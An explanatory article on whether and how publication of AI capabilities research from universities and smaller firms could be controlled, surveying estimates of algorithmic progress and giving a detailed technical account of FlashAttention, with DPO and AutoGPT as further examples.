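# Controlling the publication of AI capabilities research outside the large labs: FlashAttention, DPO and AutoGPT

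## What publication controls are and what they would cover

Publication controls are norms, reviews, conditions and laws that delay, limit or forbid the release of a research result. In artificial intelligence (AI), the debate about them mostly concerns capabilities research, which lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less computation. Examples include a new neural network design, a faster way to run an existing design, and a program that lets an existing chatbot browse the web. Researchers have usually published such work as papers on open websites and code that anyone may copy.

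The case for restricting publication rests on what other people might do with the research. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues list three dangers: a careless developer may build a system it cannot control, a malicious one may use a system to do harm, and competition may push everyone to cut corners. The case for open publication is that other people can find errors, repeat experiments and put a method to good use. Partnership on AI, which brings companies and research groups together on AI policy, holds that the responsible course in most cases is to publish as openly as possible, and looks for controls to fit the exceptions.

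### Computation, data and algorithms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model gives good answers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name three main inputs to this process, known as training. Computation is the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. Data are the texts, images and exercises the model learns from. Algorithms are the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the many techniques that keep training stable and the chips in full use.

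Researchers measure the size of a training run or an experiment by counting its arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Some methods need many chips but only for a short test, so they use few operations in total.

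Chips are expensive physical objects that fill buildings, draw power and come from a small number of factories, so a government can start counting them. Large datasets take time and money to assemble. An algorithm, by contrast, may fit into a few lines and costs almost nothing to copy. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

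Finding an algorithm can also take far less compute than using it at full scale. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is a hundred-thousandth of the figure for DeepSeek-R1. The estimate leaves out unreported failed attempts, so the whole project will have used more.

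Wasil and colleagues point out that a researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, but cannot take it back once it is public. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. Withholding a result still carries a risk for the researcher, since a rival may publish first and take the credit.

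### Measuring a better method

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Later estimates are higher and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reduction of about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. According to the essay, much of the measured gain may also come from better data. If so, "algorithmic" is partly the wrong word, and controlling the publication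 of methods would affect only some of the measured progress.

Growth in hardware adds to this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Its conservative estimate for the combined effect, including better algorithms, is tenfold a year. Algorithms therefore account for a factor of a little under three, and computation per dollar and spending would keep growing even if new methods stopped completely.

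Researchers compare single methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation would have given the same improvement as the new method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. A model trained in the usual way with 10²² FLOP scores 60% on a test.
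2. A model trained with the same 10²² FLOP, plus the new method, scores 70%.
3. Without the method, a model would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 70%.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is 5 × 10²² divided by 10²², which is 5.

A method with a gain of 5 on one test may not be as useful overall as five times the computation, because extra training tends to help with everything, whereas a method for using a calculator helps with sums. The gain can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's gain over the LSTM, the design it displaced, was about 8 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. The benefit of such a scale-dependent method grows with the amount of computation, so publishing it most helps the readers who already own the most chips. Gains from separate methods also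 do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7, they measured a combined gain of 7.9.

### What a researcher can release

"Publishing a method" covers several separate acts, and each hands over something different.

| What goes out | What the recipient gets | What stays free if a control stops only this |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The knowledge that something works, and roughly how | Products and weights from which a skilled reader may infer the idea |
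| The paper | Equations, settings and test results | Talks, conversations and code |
| The code | A working version | The paper, from which a good programmer can write new code |
| A maintained library | A version that volunteers or a company keep up to date for new chips and models | The original code and every copy of it |
| The model weights | A trained system, ready to run | The method, with which anyone who has the chips can train another |

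Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one training recipe may exist at once as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads. Restricting access to the code doesn't stop developers from talking about the recipe. Partnership on AI describes a likely failure of this kind, in which an organisation decides that its full result is unsafe but misjudges which parts are harmless, and a student rebuilds the rest from what it published.

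Partial release still has some effect, because it changes who can use a result and how soon. Partnership on AI gives the example that code for training a model on one chip is less open to abuse than code that spreads the training across hundreds. Offering a model through an online service lets people use it while its owner keeps the weights and can cut off a user.

Weights and methods also differ in how they benefit someone who obtains them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights give their holder a working system at once, while a method improves every later model the holder trains. Only people with the chips, data and skill to apply a method benefit from it in this way, though others could pass it on to them. Controls on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, therefore leave most of the question about methods unanswered.

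### The controls, from weakest to strongest

The mildest control is personal restraint. An author can decide not to write up a result, or leave out the detail that makes it work, without having to tell anyone.

Staged release is the next step up, and the best-known case is OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2. Partnership on AI distinguishes several variants by what ends the wait. In a delayed release, the author waits until safeguards are ready. A timed release happens on a date announced beforehand, and an evented release follows some outside event, such as news that another group is about to publish the same thing. In the meantime, the author can protect a claim to priority by posting a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it but can later prove that it existed when the hash was posted.

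Pre-publication review requires researchers to have someone else examine a result before they release it. The reviewer may be a committee inside a lab, a funder that sets conditions on its funding, or a conference that can reject a paper. Wasil and colleagues want labs to set up review boards for catastrophic risks, with members from the labs' safety and security teams. But slow committees tempt researchers to avoid review, and a company may present ordinary commercial secrecy as responsibility.

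Only a state can impose the remaining controls. One is the export licence, a government's permission to send a listed item, or technical knowledge about it, abroad. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) identifies a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, as the closest international precedent for software. That decision added "intrusion software" to the group's control list. Licences work better for shipments and private transfers than for a paper on an open website, which is available at home and abroad at once.

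Classification goes further and makes the information itself secret by law. The US Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon designs from the moment someone conceives them, a doctrine known as "born secret". Some critics doubt that such a broad rule is constitutional.

The strictest control is a ban on the research itself, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues include in their draft treaty. Because such a ban applies before there is anything to publish, it has to cover experiments, including private ones, while the other controls only have to cover documents.

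### Researchers whom the rules do not reach

Most proposals for governing AI act on a few large labs, the companies that train models at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. This makes sense for training, because a frontier run takes thousands of chips, few organisations have that many, and inspectors could find the buildings that house them. The advice on secrecy is also meant for these companies. Wasil and colleagues write for labs, and the security levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are for frontier developers.

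Methods also come from outside research, meaning work by universities, smaller companies, non-profits and individuals. A doctoral student has no corporate review board and may have no security officer. About half of the 36 methods catalogued in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more than eight high-end chips, which suggests that equipment is no great obstacle. Scher treats academics and small groups as a separate problem from secret state projects and known companies. Scher expects them to advance, "if at all", either slowly through many small contributions or through an entirely new approach.

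Their work can weaken even a law that restricts only large training runs, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce a given ability. Suppose a law covers only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some dangerous ability takes exactly that much to produce. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same ability will take 10²² FLOP after a little more than four years. If they improve tenfold a year, it will take that much after two. To keep covering that ability, the law would then have to include runs a hundred times smaller, which many more people can afford. Barnett's 2026 paper describes this erosion as one of the main ways governments could lose control over training, and concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well.

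Scher notes that many ideas that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one. Large experiments require the kind of hardware that governments can monitor. An outside group can propose a method but may have to rely on a lab to show that it works at scale.

Three well-known methods from outside the large labs differ in ways that matter for any publication control. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to speed up the step in which a transformer relates the parts of a text to one another, by moving less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on people's choices between answers, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that earlier methods used. AutoGPT is an agent scaffold, ordinary software that repeatedly calls a finished language model and gives it tools and memory so that it can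 pursue a goal.

FlashAttention, an efficiency method, performed about 13% more operations than the standard method in one test by Dao and colleagues but finished in less than a fifth of the time. A rule that defined capabilities research by savings in FLOP would not cover FlashAttention, so "less computation" has to include less time on the same chips. DPO, a training method, is hard to classify because making a model follow people's wishes more closely may count as safety work but also makes the model more useful. Users need a model's weights to apply DPO, so limits on releasing weights would narrow its use.

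AutoGPT needs no training, only access to somebody else's model. Davidson and colleagues mention it as an example of an agent built on a finished model, and they see a particular difficulty in improvements of this type. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. Improvements made after training often cost less than 1% of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. Scaffolds such as AutoGPT need no further training, though they can make each use of the model many times more expensive. A conference cannot review a program that its author just posts online, and a limit on large training runs does not apply to a program that trains nothing. The company that runs the underlying model can still refuse it service, unless anyone may download the model.

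## How much progress comes from outside the large labs

Controls on research outside the large labs can slow only the part of AI progress that comes from that research. Researchers have tried to estimate how large that part is by counting the methods used in well-known models, measuring the gains from individual methods, and comparing hundreds of finished models. Their answers differ, partly because they measure different things. Universities might supply many of the methods in a model but account for little of its ability. A university's method may also be most useful to a company that owns thousands of chips.

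### Counting the methods in two open models

Barnett built the 2025 catalogue of 36 methods from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they were released, and their developers described the training in detail. Barnett also examined the three earlier models they were based on. The catalogue includes methods the developers used and methods they cited as the inspiration for something they used. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each method, Barnett added up the computing operations in every training run in the original paper and noted the speed of the chips used.

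About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible under a strict limit on either operations (no more than it took to train GPT-2) or hardware (no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips). The two limits would stop different methods. Nine methods needed almost no operations, mostly because they give the same result as an older method but faster, which researchers can check in a few steps. But some of those checks need many chips at once. For example, one 2021 method for spreading training over a cluster took hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

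The hardware figure is based on incomplete records. Barnett lists hardware for only 23 methods, and 14 of those stay within eight H100s. Of the 13 methods with no hardware listed, ten took more than 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least two weeks; 10²³ FLOP would take them almost five months. Most of those ten teams probably had more chips, so the true share of methods that stay within eight H100s may be somewhat under half.

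Experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding methods that needed almost no operations, the number of operations per method grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, while chip speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which few universities have.

Barnett's appendix also lists each method's sector, and seven of the 36, about a fifth, are academic. But "industry" covers every kind of company, and at least four of the industrial methods came from firms that do not train frontier models. Adding those four brings the outside share to 11 of 36, or 31%.

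| Method | Origin | What it does | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | University, UK | Cuts text into frequent fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Under 1 |
| AdamW | University, Germany | Adjusts the weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Under 1 |
| Rotary position embedding (RoPE) | Zhuiyi Technology, China | Tells the model where each word stands | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
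| RMSNorm | University, UK | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Under 1 |
| FlashAttention | University, US | Speeds up the step that relates parts of a text | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | University, US | Spreads one long text over many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400 |
| 8-bit number formats | Graphcore, UK | Stores values in fewer digits | 5.5 × 10²¹ | Not listed |
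| Annealing on high-quality data | University, US | Saves the best data for the end of training | 1.3 × 10²³ | Not listed |
| Warp specialization | University, US | Gives groups of threads on a chip separate jobs | Negligible | Under 1 |
| Zero-bubble pipeline | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Cuts waiting time between chips | Negligible | 5 |
| Breadth-first pipeline | ServiceNow, Canada | Cuts waiting time between chips | Negligible | 8 |

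Two of the companies worked on the same problem. When a model is too big for one chip, developers can give each chip a few of the network's layers and pass the data from chip to chip. Each chip then sits idle for part of every batch, waiting for data. Lamy-Poirier (2022), in *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism*, gives the lost time as (N − 1)/M of the useful time, where N is the number of stages in the line and M is the number of pieces into which the developer cuts the batch. With 8 stages, the loss is 88% for 8 pieces and 11% for 64. But that many pieces can require a very large batch, which wastes computation because the extra examples teach the model little. Lamy-Poirier, the only author, changed how the layers are divided among the chips and the order in which they run, and trained a model of 52 billion parameters up to 43% faster than the usual software did. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024),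 in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, split one step of the calculation in two so that chips have work to do while they wait. They gained up to 23% in speed over a standard schedule and released the code. At Graphcore, a British chip company, Noune, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks*, found number formats that made training faster without losing accuracy.

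One group outside the large labs found RoPE, and another tested it at a respectable size. Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024) lists the RoPE paper's six authors as employees of Zhuiyi Technology, but one of them, Jianlin Su, had first described the idea in a series of blog posts. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, read the posts and tested the method on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, the models learned about 30% faster than with the scheme used in GPT-3. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use RoPE.

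Some of the other entries would have been hard to recognise as AI capabilities research. Warp specialization comes from a 2014 paper on programming graphics chips, published three years before the transformer. Work labelled academic doesn't always have a small budget either. The context parallelism work used 400 chips.

The 31% share could be too high or too low. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, and five of the 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, which pushes the outside share down. The absence of closed models probably pushes it up, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have unpublished methods. Barnett counts only successes, and only the work in the first paper. If a lab later spent a hundred times as much to show that a university's idea works in a large model, he would still credit the university alone. The division into sectors is also rough. Matei Zaharia is an author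 of both the context-parallelism paper, which is academic in the table, and the 480-chip cluster method, which is industrial. The largest uncertainty is how to define an outsider. Someone who regards DeepSeek as one, because it publishes freely and has far fewer chips than its American rivals, would count 16 of the 36 methods as coming from outside.

### What single methods are worth

The catalogue gives one entry each to the transformer and to a small change in number formats. Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate how much each major change had contributed. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

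Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the activation function or the rule for adjusting the weights. Most changes saved less than half of the computation. They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes: the older LSTM design, a transformer with early components, and a transformer with modern ones. The two transformers improved with extra computation at almost the same rate, so the components added after 2017 reduce the computation needed by a modest, roughly constant factor. Both transformers improved faster than the LSTM, so their advantage over it widens as models grow.

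From these curves they estimated the gains at the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

- The move from the LSTM to an early transformer saved a factor of 352.
- A correction to how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they included saved a factor of about 2.6.

Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure shares on a logarithmic scale, on which the transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total. Google researchers designed the transformer, and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, made the correction, so outside research looks minor by this measure.

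The two discoveries took very different amounts of compute, however. By Barnett's estimate, the Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer experiments. Many university groups could have run the transformer experiments, so having more chips doesn't explain why a large lab developed the transformer first.

The estimate of 3,360 is also a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap with the transformer. The estimate still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements may explain the rest. Outside groups could have supplied a good part of those.

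More importantly for the outside share, Gundlach and colleagues count only savings in FLOP. Five of the 11 outside methods (FlashAttention, warp specialization, context parallelism and the two pipeline methods) do mathematically equivalent calculations in less time or on more chips, so their benefits aren't counted. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the omission and add that such methods make large training runs more feasible.

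Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly distinguished compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large training runs, from compute-independent ones. Of the seven methods they reviewed, four were dependent, all from Google or OpenAI in their modern form. These include the transformer, with an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, with a gain of 7 to 11. The three independent methods are RoPE and layer normalisation, each with a gain of about 1.7, and FlashAttention, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. All three come mainly from universities or a smaller company. Seven methods are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, since people with few chips notice methods that don't need many.

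Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a certain error by the number the improved model needed.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
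| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two are compute-dependent methods, which hurt the smaller model and did little harm to the larger one. This fits the theory, but the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would depend on scale too. The measurements are also noisy. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, so its true gain in operations is 1, though the measured gain in the smaller model was 1.06. In the larger model, sparse attention has a reported gain of 0.96, even though it ended with a lower error than the plain model and should therefore have a gain of at least 1 by the stated formula. The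 experiments support the claim that some methods help people who have little hardware, but they are too small to show how much of frontier progress such methods explain.

### Comparing 809 finished models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, worked from finished models instead of single methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the computation that went into training it. They then fitted this equation:

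ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The left-hand side stretches the scale so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the training computation. The term δ depends only on the release period, so it captures progress that all developers share, while ν depends on the company and captures its private techniques and data. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

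Mertens and colleagues express shared progress as an amount of computation by calculating 10 to the power δ/β. With δ at 0.692 for the last period and β at 0.789, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much computation as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

Computation grew far more, rising about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that its growth alone could account for all of the improvement between the two models.

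Methods matter more in small models. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on the test used one-fiftieth of the computation of the first to do so. Shared progress and companies' own techniques contributed about equally to this saving. A publication control could affect only the shared progress, because companies already keep their own techniques private.

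The figure of 7.5 depends heavily on which models are included. For the ten major developers alone, the published coefficients give a factor of about 2, and for the larger half of their models, about 50. Outsiders estimated the computation behind several closed models, but the main pattern holds without those models. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

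The 80–90% does not measure the share of progress that publication controls cannot affect. Every developer in the sample could already use the transformer, RoPE and AdamW when the period began, so the equation does not count those methods as progress. A method that lets a company train one model on thousands of chips raises c, so the equation counts it as computation. Without published work on pipelines and parallel training, the 5,000-fold growth would have been harder to achieve. The equation also does not separate shared methods by origin, and many of them came from large labs that published them.

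### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress have the same ambiguities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including one by Whitfill and colleagues for the whole of training.

| Estimate | Saving in computation per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
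| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | Pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5× | Pretraining |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 2.5× (700× in seven years) | Reaching the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× (7.5× in some 19 months) | Progress shared by all developers |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | All stages of training |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | 10×, very uncertain | All stages of training |

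Several of these estimates are close together, but that is weak evidence that any of them is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures, all of which imply that costs halve every six to eight months, describe different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one. Even for training, the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of modern models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

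*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 analysis by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared open training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with open text collections from the same years to isolate the effect of better data. The data made more difference than the recipes, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. Outside groups publish both network designs and methods for filtering text. If Patel and Han are right, a rule that covered the designs but not the filtering methods would miss the larger source of progress.

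### Who can use a published method

The same paper may not help a small developer and a large lab equally. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose budget never changes with a frontier company whose budget keeps growing. Suppose better methods multiply the value of a given amount of computation by *a* each year, and better chips multiply the computation per dollar by *h*. The small developer's effective computation is then multiplied by *a* × *h* each year. The frontier company's is multiplied by *a* × *h* × *i*, where *i* is the factor by which its spending on computation grows each year.

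The gap in computation between the frontier company and the small developer widens forever, but whether the gap in ability also widens depends on how ability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the small developer eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. The frontier company keeps its lead on many measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the longest task a system can complete. A danger that begins at a fixed level of ability resembles the test with a ceiling, because the small developer will eventually reach that level even if the frontier has moved far beyond it.

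With chips improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, a developer on a fixed budget needs more than 11 years to gain a hundredfold in effective computation from hardware alone. Shared methods shorten this to about three years if they add a further factor of 3 a year, or to almost six if they add only 1.5, the estimate for small models. Controlling outside research would prevent only part of this speedup, because large labs publish methods too.

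Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese labs and developers of open models can make up for having about a tenth of the computation of the leading American companies. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs (loosely called distillation). Epoch AI sees no advantage for them in invention, since the richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. The large labs can copy too, and they still follow the academic literature. Distillation might reduce the computation needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited, and its argument concerns competition at the frontier, not the spread of older abilities.

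The essay also touches on post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, which all the catalogues above leave out. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. DeepSeek contributed GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training text, partly by learning from other models' outputs. The largest of these advances came from a large lab, but other useful methods were developed elsewhere. Barnett thinks post-training methods may need less computation to develop than pretraining methods, which would favour outside researchers, but warns that this may not last as labs spend more on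 reinforcement learning.

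## FlashAttention: faster training from a university group

Tri Dao and four co-authors at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention in May 2022, along with free code. FlashAttention speeds up a step in a transformer called attention.

### Why attention was slow

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. A layer usually runs many of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

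For a text of N tokens and lists of d numbers, one head's queries, keys and values fill three tables, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. The calculation has three steps:

1. S = QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens.
2. P = softmax(S) turns each row of scores into weights, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the row's total.
3. O = PV gives the output, a weighted average of the values for each token.

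S and P have N rows and N columns, so doubling the length of the text makes them four times as large. At 8,192 tokens, each has 67 million entries. With 16-bit numbers, which are two bytes long, each matrix takes about 134 MB for one head and 4.3 GB for 32 heads. With d at 128, Q, K and V each take only 67 MB for all 32 heads.

These tables are too big for the fastest part of a chip's memory. Dao and colleagues did most of their tests on Nvidia's A100, which has 40 to 80 GB of slower memory that moves 1.5 to 2 TB a second. Each of its 108 processing units also has 192 KB of fast memory. The fast memory moves about 19 TB a second but holds only about 20 MB in total.

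Standard code ran the three steps as separate programs, each of which read its input from slow memory and wrote its result back. It therefore wrote both S and P to slow memory and read them back. For 32 heads and 8,192 tokens, that is about 17 GB of traffic, which takes about 11 milliseconds at 1.5 TB a second. The multiplications would take about 3.5 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

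Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these approximations saved little or no time, because their designers had focused on reducing operations and ignored memory traffic.

### How FlashAttention works

The natural remedy is to work on small blocks that fit in fast memory. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the total for the whole row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, because large scores would otherwise produce numbers too big for the computer to store. So a program seems to need the whole row before it can compute any weight.

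FlashAttention avoids this by computing a provisional answer and correcting it after each block:

1. Cut Q, K and V into blocks of rows, a technique known as tiling.
2. Load one block of K and V into fast memory.
3. Load a block of Q, together with the provisional output for those tokens.
4. Compute the scores for this pair of blocks and their exponentials, without sending either to slow memory.
5. Correct the provisional output and write it back.
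6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every block of Q, then go back to step 2 for the next block of K and V.

The correction in step 5 needs only two extra numbers per token: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the running total of the exponentials. Call the output so far o. In the new block, let b be the largest score, s the total of the exponentials and w the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials, with b subtracted from every score first. The updated numbers are:

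- m′ = max(m, b)
- ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + e^(b − m′) · s
- o′ = (e^(m − m′) · ℓ · o + e^(b − m′) · w) / ℓ′

The factors e^(m − m′) and e^(b − m′) put the old and new sums on the same scale. For example, suppose a token has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0 against four other tokens, whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The program processes these four tokens two at a time.

| | m | ℓ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
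| After the first two scores | 2 | 1.368 | 17.31 |
| After all four scores | 3 | 1.553 | 26.21 |
| Ordinary softmax on all four at once | 3 | 1.553 | 26.21 |

Dao and colleagues prove by induction that this always works. If the provisional output is correct for the blocks so far, the update keeps it correct when one more block is added, so after the last block it equals ordinary attention. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the original tests, GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention improved almost identically to those trained with standard code. Rounding can matter more when numbers are stored at lower precision, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses such failures in training with FlashAttention.

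Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight in the network. Standard code saves all of P for the backward pass. FlashAttention saves only the output, m and ℓ, and recomputes P block by block during the backward pass. One formula in this pass calls for a sum across an entire row of P, but Dao and colleagues show that the same sum comes from multiplying two short lists, the token's output and its gradient. Recomputing P is why FlashAttention performs more operations than standard attention. In the test where FlashAttention took less than a fifth of the time, it cut traffic to slow memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB.

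Standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to Nd + N². If fast memory holds M values, with M between d and Nd, a block of K and V has about M/d rows, so there are about Nd/M blocks. For each block, FlashAttention goes through all of Q and the output, which is about Nd values, so the total data moved is proportional to N²d²/M. This is smaller than N² by a factor of M/d², or about 12 if d is 64 and fast memory holds 50,000 values. If d is 128, the factor is only about 3, and Dao and colleagues did measure smaller speedups for larger heads.

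The FlashAttention paper also proves that no exact method can improve on this rate of growth for every size of fast memory, M. When M equals Nd, the formula gives Nd, and any method has to access at least that much data to read its input. A method could still do better at some particular memory size.

### What it achieved in 2022

Dao and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 on eight A100s and compared the training times with those of two widely used programs, one from Hugging Face and the other Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

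| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

Attention ran up to 7.6 times faster than in standard code, but it is only part of training, so the overall gain was smaller. Training time for BERT-large, an older model that processes short passages, fell from 20.0 minutes to 17.4.

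FlashAttention helped most with long texts. Because it never stores S or P in full, its extra memory grows in proportion to N, and it used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods. On a 40 GB chip, standard attention ran out of memory beyond 4,096 tokens in the combined forward and backward test, while FlashAttention reached 65,536. Processing time still grew with the square of the length, and a text 64 times as long took roughly 3,700 times as long.

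A longer context, the stretch of text a model can use at once, also made some models better. GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days with a 4,096-token context, faster than Megatron-LM trained it with 1,024 tokens, and predicted text more accurately. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a classifier's score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. FlashAttention also produced the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a puzzle in which the model reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a line joins two points. It scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

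### Later versions and their users

Each version after the first had to fit new chips or make better use of existing ones.

| Version | Who built it | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Tri Dao | Spreads a single long text over more of the chip's processing units |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Jay Shah, Dao and colleagues | Overlaps data movement, multiplication and softmax on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and can use 8-bit numbers |
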